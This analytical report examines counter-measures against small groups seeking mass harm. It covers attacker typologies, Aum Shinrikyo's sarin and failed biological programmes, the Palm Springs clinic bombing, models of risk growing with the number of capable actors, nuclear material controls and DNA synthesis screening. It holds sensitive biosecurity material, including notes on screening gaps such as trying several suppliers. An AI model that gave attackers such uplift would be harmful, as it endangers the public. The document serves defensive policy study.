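# Regulation, surveillance and treatment against small groups seeking mass harm, and which of them keep working as the means spread

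## Who might attempt mass harm, and where they can be stopped

Individuals and small groups have long killed strangers for political, religious and private reasons, usually a few at a time and rarely by the thousand. The weapons that could kill millions have stayed with governments. Nine states have nuclear weapons (Nick Bostrom, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, 2019), and as far as anyone knows, no group outside government has ever had one.

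That division depends on attacks being difficult. A nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, but other means of mass killing, especially biological ones, may not stay as hard. A *capable actor* is a person or group able to carry out a given kind of attack from start to finish. *Diffusion* is the growth in the number of capable actors as knowledge, materials, services and AI help become easier to get. A counter-measure *scales* if it can hold the risk steady as that number grows, with burdens society would accept. Many existing measures date from when capable actors were few, and it is an open question which of them would scale.

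An attack needs a motive, a means and preparation that goes undetected until the attackers are ready, and the damage it does depends on the victims' defences. Each type of counter-measure works on one of these four points. Treatment and programmes that turn people away from violence target motive. Controls on materials, equipment, dangerous knowledge and AI models target means. Surveillance, informants and tips from relatives or suppliers expose preparation. Vaccines and protective equipment limit the damage if an attack goes ahead.

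Bostrom's list of ways to survive a dangerous technology overlaps with this one. A society could restrict technological development, change the mix of motives in its population, or build extremely effective *preventive policing*, which means watching people closely enough to stop a prohibited act before they complete it. His fourth route, effective global governance, mainly concerns rivalry between states, but it also matters for small groups because a country with lax rules can supply attackers everywhere else.

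### Who would want to

Writers on existential risk had catalogued the weapons in some detail but said little about the people who might use them. Torres (2016) tried to fill this gap in *Agential Risks* by asking who would press a doomsday button if every citizen had one. Anyone who wanted human extinction would have to accept their own death and want everyone else's. That rules out most terrorists, including nationalists, separatists and Marxists, who want to change the world and have their people go on living in it. Wanting to cripple civilisation permanently but leave survivors requires a less unusual motive.

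Torres sorted those who might attempt mass harm into five types: superintelligent AI systems with goals of their own, idiosyncratic actors, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Superintelligent systems and states require different remedies from small groups, so counter-measures against small groups apply to the other three types.

Idiosyncratic actors have a private grudge or a delusion. Torres's examples are the two teenagers behind the Columbine school massacre of 1999 and Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who lost a zoning dispute and in 2004 drove an armoured bulldozer through buildings in his town, then shot himself. Torres suspected that this type has the most potential members. Ecoterrorists believe that the planet would be better off without humans, or without industry. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", wanted to bring down technological society. Most radical environmentalists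 are peaceful, however, and even the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement rejects violence. Among religious terrorists, Torres worried most about apocalyptic groups, who believe that the world must be destroyed to be saved. Torres found no notable group that had yet sought to kill everyone, including its own members.

Torres thought the Columbine killers would have pressed the button and that Kaczynski probably would have, but these judgments are guesses. Murdering schoolmates doesn't show that a teenager wants strangers on another continent dead. The typology is more useful for deciding where to look for such people than for estimating how many there are.

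Bostrom used the term *apocalyptic residual* for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation, even at high cost to themselves, whatever their motives. These may include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, mental illness or a wish to see what would happen, so the group is broader than Torres's would-be exterminators. Bostrom held that its existence almost follows from the law of large numbers, given that any randomly chosen person has some "small but appreciable" chance of wanting such destruction. The argument depends mostly on that chance being "appreciable". If it were one in a hundred billion, there would probably be no such person among eight billion people. Bostrom gave no figure, so the evidence that such people exist has to come from those who have tried.

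Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, also thought it almost certain that at least a handful of people would choose to exterminate humanity. They found some reassurance in how much harder such an attack is for one person than for several, because several people must share the motive, which in practice means sharing an ideology, and they expected few ideologies to lead a group that far. This reassurance holds only while such an attack requires a group. They described three of the most plausible ideologies: a belief that destruction will usher in a better world, extreme environmentalism, and a strong form of negative utilitarianism, the moral view that reducing suffering comes before everything else, which could make ending all human life count as a kindness.

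### Aum Shinrikyo

The fullest record of a group that wanted to cause a catastrophe and had the money to pursue it is that of Aum Shinrikyo, in Japan. Much of what outsiders know about its laboratories comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which drew on interviews with key members, some of them on death row. The account below largely follows *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research.

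Aum began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio run by Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist who later took the name Shoko Asahara. He first predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers would avert, then taught that nobody could avert it and only the cult would survive, and finally that the cult should bring it on. The violence also escalated. In 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and the leadership secretly burned the body. The next year members killed a friend of his who wanted to leave, and then a lawyer representing members' families, and the lawyer's wife and baby son. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won almost no votes. After that humiliation Asahara turned to weapons of mass destruction.

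By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It bought a military helicopter, as well as land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a physician. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the crimes, while ordinary members staffed the production sites, often without knowing what the sites were for.

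Aum's biological programme failed. The cult first tried to make botulinum toxin. It produced an estimated 450 metric tons of liquid and in 1990 sprayed large volumes of it from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and a member who had nearly drowned in a tank of the liquid showed no symptoms. Aum turned to anthrax in 1992, but its strain was a harmless one used in vaccines. When members sprayed it from the roof of a cult building in 1993, neighbours complained of the smell. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later.

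Sarin, a nerve agent, worked better. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) counts three releases within about a year. In March 1994 the cult tried to kill the leader of a rival religious movement, but the sprayer malfunctioned and contaminated its operators. In June 1994 an attack in the town of Matsumoto killed seven people. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin in five carriages on three lines of the Tokyo subway during the morning rush hour. Earlier accounts give twelve or thirteen deaths, but *Survivors, relatives mark 31 years since sarin gas attack on Tokyo subway* (Japan Today, 2026) and *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (Jiji Press, 2026) both give 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured. Japan executed Asahara in 2018, but three successor groups still exist.

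Aum succeeded with chemical weapons but failed with biological ones. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig attributed the difference to the fact that trained people can follow a chemical recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". Specialists call this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that comes from practice and that written instructions do not pass on. Bleek added that even with a harmful strain, Aum would still have faced unsolved production and dispersal problems. Asahara reportedly concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into a dead end.

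Bleek conceded that one case this odd cannot support much generalisation, and he found it both worrying and reassuring. Aum made mistakes that a later group might avoid. It also kept going after every failure, and it left traces. In late 1990, police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult mistook the arrests for the start of a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, interrupting preparations that the police did not know about.

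### A bombing in Palm Springs

A much smaller case, involving one or two people, shows the same four points. On 17 May 2025 a car bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The suspected bomber, 25-year-old Guy Edward Bartkus, died in the blast, which injured four other people and threw debris across 250 yards (Los Angeles Times, 2025). TRT World's *One killed as bomb explodes near California reproductive health clinic* reported that the FBI called it "an intentional act of terrorism".

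In June federal prosecutors charged a second man, Daniel Park, 32. They alleged that he had shipped and paid for large quantities of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser ingredient that can also be used in explosives (Justice Department, *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*). The rest of this account of Park is also allegation. The two men had met in online forums for anti-natalism, the view that bringing people into existence is wrong, and bonded over a belief "that people shouldn't exist" (OPB, *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*, 2025). Park spent about two weeks at Bartkus's home early that year, and according to Fox News' *Large explosion occurs outside Palm Springs fertility clinic*, he also put questions to an AI chatbot. Relatives told investigators that the pair had been "running experiments"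 in the garage. The relatives had not raised any concern with officials.

The motive came close to the third ideology on Kallenborn and Ackerman's list, for which they had found no violent group two years earlier. The material was 270 pounds of a common chemical. People in the house saw the preparation, but nobody outside heard of it. The clinic said its staff were unhurt and its stored embryos were safe. Nothing in the public record shows that either man would have used a weapon that could kill millions. But a person who thinks humans should not exist, and who is willing to die to bomb one clinic, is some evidence that the residual includes real people.

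### How much a small group could do

Kallenborn and Ackerman asked whether terrorists could end humanity or cause a global collapse, and found three ways they might. The first is an attack meant to cause the catastrophe, either directly with the group's own weapons or indirectly by leading states to use theirs. Of existing weapons, they thought only engineered pathogens could even plausibly let a small group do this directly, because a contagious organism copies and spreads itself. Terrorists could not gather enough nuclear weapons, so they would have to set off a war between nuclear-armed states by breaking into command systems, faking a missile warning or framing a rival government for an attack.

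The second pathway is to sabotage a protective effort. If a large asteroid were heading for Earth, a sympathiser inside the space agency could kill everyone by wrecking the mission to deflect it. This takes modest skill, but it works only when some other catastrophe is already close.

The third, systemic harm, is a side effect that the attackers need not intend. After a biological attack, a government might ban the research that would have stopped the next natural pandemic, or neglect other dangers while it hunted terrorists. It might also overreact. Kallenborn and Ackerman described governments that adopt ubiquitous surveillance out of real fear, which later authoritarians could exploit. Any assessment of a counter-measure should include that possibility, because such a response can do damage on the scale of the attack itself.

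They found that ambition has "historically vastly outweighed" capability, and that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term. In an interview with Stone (2023), *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*, Ackerman said the risk was "not something that I would lose sleep over at the moment". By existential harm they meant the end of humanity or of civilisation, and they had little doubt that terrorists with biological weapons could cause mass deaths short of that. Their low estimate therefore does not cover an attack that kills a hundred thousand people.

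### What the quiet record proves

A good deal of history supports the sceptics. After Aum, senior politicians and political scientists forecast a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). The decade passed without one. The Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019, only 38 of which involved biological weapons. If a rich cult with thousands of members could not manage a mass-casualty attack, and hardly anybody else has tried, it is natural to infer that the threat is small.

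An attack requires someone who both wants to carry it out and can, and the historical record shows only how often the two have coincided. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would use a weapon of mass killing, and that skilled people are as likely to do so as anyone else. Five hundred capable people would then have about one chance in 2,000 of including such a person. Fifty thousand would have about one chance in twenty. Five million would include about five, and the cumulative risk would grow each year they kept the capability. With only a few hundred capable people, we would expect decades without an attack whether the share were one in a million or zero.

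So although the record is good evidence that mass killing has been hard, we can infer little from it about how many people would do it if it were easy. But anyone can make this argument about any feared technology, and no number of peaceful years will refute it. It is persuasive only if the capability for mass killing is in fact spreading.

### How capability spreads

In biology, the main process is deskilling, in which the same result takes less education, talent and experience as techniques improve. Kallenborn and Ackerman pointed to gene editing, cheaper DNA synthesis, online teaching and a trade in used laboratory equipment. In 2017 a small company, Tonix, synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to people. Each year hundreds of student teams enter the iGEM genetic engineering competition, and the winners do work that only advanced laboratories could do several years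 earlier. Most of these techniques spread because they have peaceful uses.

Secrecy only delays the spread of the means to cause mass harm. Bostrom imagined a world in which anyone could make a nuclear explosion from glass, metal and a battery, and the first physicist to notice tried to keep it secret. He would have to tell colleagues why they should stop publishing, which would spread the secret, and others would discover it on their own.

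Experts disagree about how far deskilling has gone. Some think that tacit knowledge and gaps in basic biology still protect the world from small groups, and Aum's experience with its fermenters supports this view. Kallenborn and Ackerman, writing in 2023, expected groups to overcome these obstacles in time and named AI among the advances that could lower them considerably. Researchers can measure how much *uplift* AI systems give, meaning how much more a person can do with them than with other available help.

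This report judges counter-measures at the same three stages in the spread of the means to cause mass harm. The numbers are round, and real capability would spread unevenly between countries and trades.

At the *specialist stage*, the people capable of mass harm are experts numbering in the hundreds. A government could list them, their colleagues know them, and they depend on a small number of laboratories and suppliers. Background checks and monitoring of laboratory staff, both of which Bostrom proposed for biology, suit this stage.

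At the *practitioner stage*, tens of thousands of trained people could cause mass harm. They have diplomas and employers, so licensing them is still conceivable, but no official could know them all. Bostrom describes a scenario that fits this stage, in which five semi-skilled people need a year to make a weapon. He thought most cities would escape if the weapon were a single crude nuclear device. But if it were a pathogen, one release could kill billions, so civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

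By the *public stage*, millions of ordinary people are able to cause mass harm, and their training and purchases look no different from their neighbours'. They mostly no longer need like-minded partners, so someone with a private grudge can act as readily as someone with an ideology. Accidents also become more common. Torres expected hobbyists with home laboratories to release pathogens by mistake, because professionals in regulated laboratories already have. Addressing people's motives would not prevent such accidents.

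The means for some kinds of attack have spread further than for others. A fertiliser bomb is already within reach of ordinary people who can get the ingredients. Aum needed trained staff and a great deal of money to make sarin. Kallenborn and Ackerman judged that a pathogen that could end civilisation was still far beyond even a state-backed terrorist group.

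## How the danger grows with the number of capable people

The danger depends on how many people could carry out a catastrophic attack and how likely each of them is to do so in a given year. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019), Sotos used only these two quantities to model how long a civilisation survives.

Let E be the number of capable actors and P the chance that any one of them attacks in a given year. Sotos assumed that a single attack ends civilisation, so to get through a year, everyone must refrain. One person refrains with probability 1 − P. If people decide independently, all E of them refrain with probability (1 − P)^E, and the chance of surviving y years is

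(1 − P)^(E × y)

When P is small, this is almost exactly e^(−E × P × y). It falls to one half when y is about 0.7/(E × P), which is the median survival time. The mean is 1/(E × P).

If 10,000 capable actors each have a one-in-ten-million chance of attacking per year, E × P is 0.001, the median survival time is 693 years, and the risk of catastrophe in the next ten years is about 1%. With a million capable actors, each no more likely to attack, the median falls to seven years and the ten-year risk rises to 63%.

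A yearly chance of one in ten million per person is near the low end of what Bostrom expected. He thought it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" of people who would seek mass harm whatever the punishment. If the share were one in a million and each of them acted about once in ten years, the yearly chance per person would be one in ten million.

Sotos estimated E from the number of people writing genetics papers listed in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Even with optimistic assumptions about motives, he calculated a median survival time for human civilisation of decades to centuries.

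### The argument from silent skies

Cooper (2013) had already made a similar argument in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*. He reasoned that any species that can build rockets has computers and will almost immediately use them to work out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone.

Cooper and Sotos both offered their models as answers to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe seems to have room for many civilisations but shows no sign of any others. Such an answer has to apply to almost every civilisation. As *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) points out, if only 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, the survivors would still leave much the same puzzle. Sotos's model meets this requirement because half of the remaining civilisations die in each median survival time, so after 80 of those periods only one in 2^80,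 or about one in 10^24, survives.

The case for Sotos's model has to come from evidence about E and P on Earth, not from the fact that we see no sign of alien civilisations. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* finds that, once we properly account for the scientific uncertainties, it was never unlikely that we would be alone in the galaxy, or even in the observable universe. If so, we don't need a special explanation, such as biotechnology killing civilisations, for why we see no one else, and their absence gives us no reason to be pessimistic about human survival.

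### If the number keeps growing

The calculation above held E fixed. Suppose instead that E starts at 10,000 and grows continuously at 10% a year, which doubles it about every seven years. The expected number of attacks by year T is then

E × P × (e^(0.1 × T) − 1)/0.1

where E is the starting number. The median survival time is the point at which this total reaches 0.69. With P still at one in ten million, the 693 years shrink to a little over 42. By then about 700,000 people are capable of an attack.

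Growth in E also reduces the delay that a counter-measure provides. If E is fixed, halving P doubles the median from 693 years to 1,386. If E is growing at 10%, halving P raises the median only from about 42 years to about 49. The gain is seven years because E doubles in that time, which offsets the halving of P. An *interception rate* of 99%, meaning that the authorities stop 99 of every 100 attempts before they do harm, has the same effect as dividing P by a hundred. With E fixed, it would raise the median to more than 69,000 years. With E growing at 10%, it offsets between six and seven doublings, which adds about 46 years.

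Slowing the growth helps more than most one-off reductions. If E grew at 5% a year instead of 10%, the median would rise by 29 years, to about 71. Cutting P to a tenth while E still grew at 10% would add only 23 years. This is a point in favour of measures that keep capability from spreading, even if they never catch an attacker.

The 10% rate is only an illustration, and real growth could come in jumps. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a study for the AI policy institute GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimated how many people worldwide could engineer a virus alone or in a group of up to five. Without much help from AI, his central estimate was 89,000. It rose to 981,000 in a scenario where AI systems enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza and also helped attackers plan. Growth on that scale would take 24 years at 10% a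 year, but the release of one capable AI system could bring it about much faster.

### Why halving the number of attackers may achieve little

Bostrom was also pessimistic about changing people's motives, but for a different reason. He argued that halving the apocalyptic residual would plausibly cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10%, far less than the 50% one might at first expect from halving the number of attackers.

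The figure comes from uncertainty about how destructive a new weapon would be. Bostrom counted civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population died, or if world output fell by more than half for over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people. Killing that many would take some 1,200 attackers if each could kill a million people, 120 if each could kill ten million, twelve if each could kill a hundred million, and only one or two if each could kill more than a billion.

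Bostrom thought these levels of destructiveness might be roughly equally likely, given a technology that let an average person kill at least a million. The number of attackers needed would then be about as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution, because the probability is spread evenly over powers of ten.

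Suppose there are enough attackers to devastate civilisation with any of these weapons, and half of them then give up. Civilisation is now spared only if the weapon requires more attackers than remain. Halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 powers of ten, the base-10 logarithm of 2. If the possible weapons span three powers of ten, as in the example above, that step covers a tenth of them, which is Bostrom's 10%. If they span six, it covers a twentieth, which is his 5%. By the same arithmetic, removing 99 of every 100 attackers would cut the risk by between a third and two thirds.

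In Sotos's model, however, halving P can halve the risk. The two results are compatible because how much halving P helps depends on how many attacks are expected. The table shows the chance of at least one successful attack in ten years, calculated with Sotos's formula and a P of one in ten million.

| Capable actors | Attacks expected in ten years | No counter-measure | P halved | 99% of attempts intercepted |
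|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (specialist stage) | 0.0005 | 0.05% | 0.025% | 0.0005% |
| 50,000 (practitioner stage) | 0.05 | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.05% |
| 5 million (public stage) | 5 | 99.3% | 91.8% | 4.9% |
| 50 million (later in the public stage) | 50 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 39% |

While the expected number of attacks is well below one, the risk is roughly equal to that number, so halving P roughly halves the risk. With five attacks expected, halving P reduces the risk by less than 8%, because two or three attacks are still expected and in this model one is enough. With 50 expected, halving P makes no visible difference. Bostrom's argument concerns worlds like those in the lower rows, where devastation is nearly certain unless society changes a great deal. A 99% interception rate is far more useful there than halving P, but it still leaves five million capable people as dangerous as 50,000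 whom nobody is trying to stop.

Bostrom made an exception for the years just after a dangerous discovery, when using it would require particular expertise and a particular type of laboratory. Closer screening of applicants to those laboratories could then make a "meaningful dent" in the risk, and the delay would give society time to prepare a more lasting solution. This fits the top row of the table.

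His figure of 5 to 10% depends on an assumption about weapons that nobody has invented, and he said only that we should "arguably" make that assumption. Halving the residual could remove nearly all of the risk if any such weapon needed hundreds of users and the residual was barely that large, but we currently have no good reason to think that both conditions hold.

### Where the model is too simple

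Sotos's formula assumes that capable actors decide independently, that P stays the same, that every attack is final, and that the number of people who write genetics papers is a fair proxy for E. None of these assumptions is quite true, and some of the errors overstate the danger while others understate it.

Attackers imitate one another. Bostrom expected that once somebody had destroyed a city with an easily made bomb, the possibility would be on everyone's mind. Imitation makes no difference if the first attack kills everyone, but P could jump after an attack that civilisation survived, and stay high for years.

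Independence also fails, less obviously, because we don't know P. Suppose there is an even chance that P is zero and an even chance that it is two in ten million, so the average is still one in ten million. With a million capable actors and P known to be one in ten million, the chance of surviving a century is about one in 22,000. With P uncertain, the chance is at least one half, because there is an even chance that nobody ever attacks. The figure of one in 10^24 civilisations is unreliable for the same reason. If P differs between civilisations, those with a very low P survive much longer than the formula predicts. The correction hardly matters for the near future, because with 10,000 capable actors the ten-year risk is about 1% either way.

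An attack might also be impossible for technical reasons. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, used the name "Friendly World Hypothesis" for the view that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without much stronger policing or world government. He didn't think anyone could test this in the usual way, because it is a claim about all possible future technologies. The fact that nature has produced nothing of the kind in billions of years may offer little reassurance. Nielsen answered a similar argument about exotic states of matter by pointing out that chance explores only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, whereas somebody who understands the subject can search for the dangerous ones.

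Righetti assumed that people's chance of trying to make a virus as a weapon varies with their training. He put it at about three in ten million a year for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, a tenth of that for other science graduates, and a thirtieth of it for everyone else. In his AI scenario, most of the newly capable people come from the groups with lower rates, so an elevenfold rise in capable actors produces only a sevenfold rise in the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people, from 0.15% to 1.05%.

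Those totals give a rough check on the value of P used above. Righetti assumed about one attack in five would grow into an epidemic. Dividing his yearly risk by one fifth, and then by the number of capable actors, gives an average P of about 0.8 in ten million without AI help and 0.5 in ten million with it, both close to one in ten million. But his rates are judgements, and he rated the evidence on how many people would want to do this as low.

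The historical record allows another, even rougher check. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports that scientists at workshops in Switzerland could name only one large-scale misuse of research in their field, the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001. If about 100,000 people have had the relevant skills over the 25 years since, one case gives a rate of four in ten million per person per year. The 100,000 is a guess, there could easily have been no cases or three, and posting anthrax is a much smaller crime than trying to kill everyone. The record therefore only makes values of P hundreds of times higher look unlikely.

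P also depends on how much work an attack takes. Righetti compared past terrorist plots, a survey of experts and forecasters, and records of how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. He concluded that doubling the time required cuts the number of people who persist by about half. Of would-be attackers ready to put in one month, about 32% would last three months and 8% a full year. If a new tool cut the work from a year to three months, about four times as many of them would finish, even if no one's intentions changed. Easier methods therefore raise both E and P, so the growth calculation above, which raised only E, could be too optimistic.

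The number of people who write genetics papers is a poor measure of E. Many of them could not carry out an attack. Righetti estimated that about one in five people with doctorates in laboratory biology could synthesise a virus today, given a laboratory and no police interference. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* calls it a myth that the growth of amateur biology has put the knowledge and tools for bioterrorism within easy reach. Sotos's E is therefore probably too high for the present. But a count of authors also leaves out people who don't publish, who would make up most of E later. Righetti estimated that about 20 million science graduates worldwide could afford the equipment. In his AI scenario, 11% of them could synthesise a virus under the same conditions, compared with 1% without AI.

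### Attacks that civilisation survives

The assumption that every attack ends civilisation matters most for policy. An attack with a contagious virus might infect a few people and die out, or it might kill millions. Righetti used a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths for an engineered epidemic, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. An epidemic of that size would be among the worst disasters in modern history, but civilisation would survive it.

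The damage from an attack depends on the defences in place as well as the weapon. Nielsen made the comparison with fire, which is much less dangerous where there are fire-retardant materials, fire engines and building laws. Likewise, whether a virus causes a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity. Sotos doubted that defences could be relied on, but if they work at all, they reduce the damage from each attack that gets through.

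For survivable attacks the quantity to watch is the expected harm per year:

expected deaths = attempts × share not intercepted × deaths per attack

The expected number of attempts each year is E × P, where E is the number of capable actors and P is the chance that any one of them makes an attempt that year. If E is one million, P is one in ten million, 90% of attempts are intercepted and each successful attack kills a million people, expected deaths are 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000,000, or 10,000 a year. In most years nobody would die, but about once a century an attack would kill a million people. If E grew to ten million, expected deaths would rise to 100,000 a year unless P, the share of attempts that succeed or the deaths per attack fell. Raising the interception rate from 90% to 99% would bring the figure back to 10,000, as would defences that cut the deaths per attack to 100,000.

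Under this formula, a programme that persuaded half of would-be attackers to give up would prevent half of the expected deaths at any stage of diffusion. It would save more lives at the public stage than at the specialist stage, because there would be more attacks to prevent. Bostrom's argument therefore does not justify dismissing measures that remove only part of the danger, unless civilisation could not survive the attacks.

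That holds only while the losses simply add up. In Bostrom's easy-bomb scenario, no single attacker could destroy civilisation, but hundreds of people who had never met might each destroy a city, and together those attacks would destroy civilisation. A society that could recover from one engineered epidemic in a century might not recover from one every year. Past some rate of attack, attacks that are survivable one at a time together become the final kind, and a halving achieves as little as in the bottom rows of the table.

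Righetti put the expected toll of engineered epidemics at about 2,000 deaths a year without AI help and 14,000 with it. Six subject-matter experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed his work and gave central estimates of 2,000 without AI help and 8,000 with it. Because they were responding to his analysis, their agreement supports it less than separate estimates would. His 90% range for the AI scenario is also very wide, from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. A government cannot use estimates this imprecise to decide exactly how much to spend, but they are more useful for working out how much a counter-measure has to improve as capability spreads.

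### What a measure has to do to scale

To scale, a measure must hold risk steady. For attacks that would end civilisation, that risk is the yearly chance that one succeeds, and for survivable attacks it is expected deaths per year. In either case, if E grows tenfold, something else in the formula has to shrink to a tenth. The alternative is to stop E from growing.

In Righetti's AI scenario the yearly risk of an epidemic rises sevenfold, so holding it at its earlier level would mean preventing six of every seven epidemics that attackers would otherwise cause. The requirement is much harder over the whole range of diffusion, because E grows 10,000-fold between the specialist stage, with 500 capable actors, and the public stage, with five million. If the police missed half of all attempts at the specialist stage, they could miss only one in 20,000 at the public stage to keep the risk the same,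 assuming that P and the damage per attack didn't change. Several measures could achieve this together, because the failure rates of independent measures multiply.

Holding the yearly risk steady is also only the minimum. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, civilisation would have a median survival time of 693 years, so long-term safety requires the yearly risk to keep falling.

The burden a measure places on people can rule it out even if it would otherwise work. Close checks on 500 specialists impose a small total burden, even if each check is intrusive, and people who choose such work can accept them as a condition of the job. At the public stage, the same checks would fall on millions of people, nearly all of them harmless, and even a small error rate would harm many of them.

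Growth in E eventually overtakes any measure that always removes the same fraction of the danger, however large that fraction is. If E grows 10% a year, each halving of the danger still gives about seven years' delay, which could be long enough to put a better measure in place.

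## Controls on materials, equipment and licensed users

Controls on materials and equipment aim to stop the number of people and groups capable of mass harm from growing. Someone who knows how to build a weapon still cannot build it without an essential ingredient, however much money or expert help they have.

These controls work best at a *chokepoint*, an input that every route to an attack needs and that few suppliers provide. Officials list the input, describing it precisely enough for sellers to tell whether a product is covered. They license the people and firms who may hold it, and require sellers to check who is buying it and why. Inspectors compare stocks with records, and courts punish anyone who sells or holds the input without permission. If the list omits an input, the later steps don't cover it either. Singapore's export controls cover synthetic genetic material, for example,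 but according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, its law on domestic use and transfer lists only natural pathogens.

Attackers can get around controls on an input by switching to an uncontrolled one (*substitution*), stealing from a licence holder, buying from a country with weaker rules, or making the input themselves. How easy these are depends less on the penalties than on how hard the input is to make and how many other people need it.

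### From plutonium to window glass

The case for controlling materials is strongest for nuclear weapons. A bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes an industrial plant that few states have managed to build. Hardly anyone outside governments and the nuclear industry has a use for these materials, so very strict rules inconvenience very few people.

Knowledge has not been the main obstacle to building nuclear weapons. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a design that experts judged credible. Many more people have become physicists since then. If knowledge were enough, nuclear weapons would have reached the practitioner stage decades ago, but only governments are known to have them.

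Theft is the weak point in controls on nuclear material. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch nuclear plant near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in small amounts over several months without the plant noticing. Police caught him by chance when they arrested acquaintances of his over a different theft. He had too little for a bomb, as did the smugglers in other publicly known cases, but nobody can count the undetected thefts. One response is to keep the material in fewer places. More than 50 countries held weapons-usable material in the early 1990s, and fewer than half as many do now.

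Bostrom used an imaginary bomb made of glass, metal and a battery to show what happens when there is no chokepoint. A government could not realistically remove metal, because civilisation can hardly do without it. It could ban glassmaking and confiscate window panes, but pieces of glass would lie around for a long time. It could seize batteries, though some people would have hidden theirs first. Bostrom thought politicians would probably find the will to try these measures only after explosions had destroyed a few cities. Even in this scenario, which he considered optimistic, they would then need paid informants, frequent police raids on homes, continuous digital monitoring and punishments as harsh as execution on the spot.

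Once a weapon can be made from a material as common as glass, banning the material does little except define the crime, and prevention depends on surveillance. Most real inputs fall between plutonium and glass, and it is often hard to tell which they resemble more.

### Screening orders for DNA

Made-to-order DNA is the best candidate for a chokepoint in biology. A laboratory sends a supplier a sequence as a computer file, and the supplier builds the molecule and ships it. An attacker who could not get a sample of a dangerous virus might try to build it from synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call synthesis the key place to intercept misuse because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical genetic material.

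Unlike plutonium, synthetic DNA has a huge number of harmless buyers, mostly drug companies, universities and contract research firms. Controls therefore have to catch the rare dangerous order without delaying the rest. In 2006 a British newspaper showed how few checks existed by buying a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier. Large suppliers later formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common way to screen orders.

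Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA synthesis company, describes how suppliers screen orders in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If part of it matches (a *sequence of concern*), the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

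The British government's guidance is more specific about customers. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, suppliers should verify a customer's identity for every order, keep the details, and ask for an update every 18 months. Customers should declare any sequence of concern and explain why they need it. For some regulated organisms, they must also prove they are legally allowed to have the sequence. An honest researcher at a known institute can answer these questions easily, but someone with no institution or plausible project would have to invent answers, which the supplier could check by calling the supposed employer.

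Tests have found gaps in current screening. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) set out targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening. They want more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. They also want honest customers to keep getting DNA cheaply and easily.

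Even these targets would leave large gaps. If 80% of suppliers screen and nine in ten of those recognise a dangerous order, a randomly chosen supplier has a 72% chance of refusing it. But a buyer who could try three suppliers, with the same odds each time, would have a 63% chance of getting past at least one. So it matters that suppliers report refused orders to somebody who can act on them. This also explains another of the targets, that policies and disclosures should keep a would-be attacker from working out which suppliers are lax.

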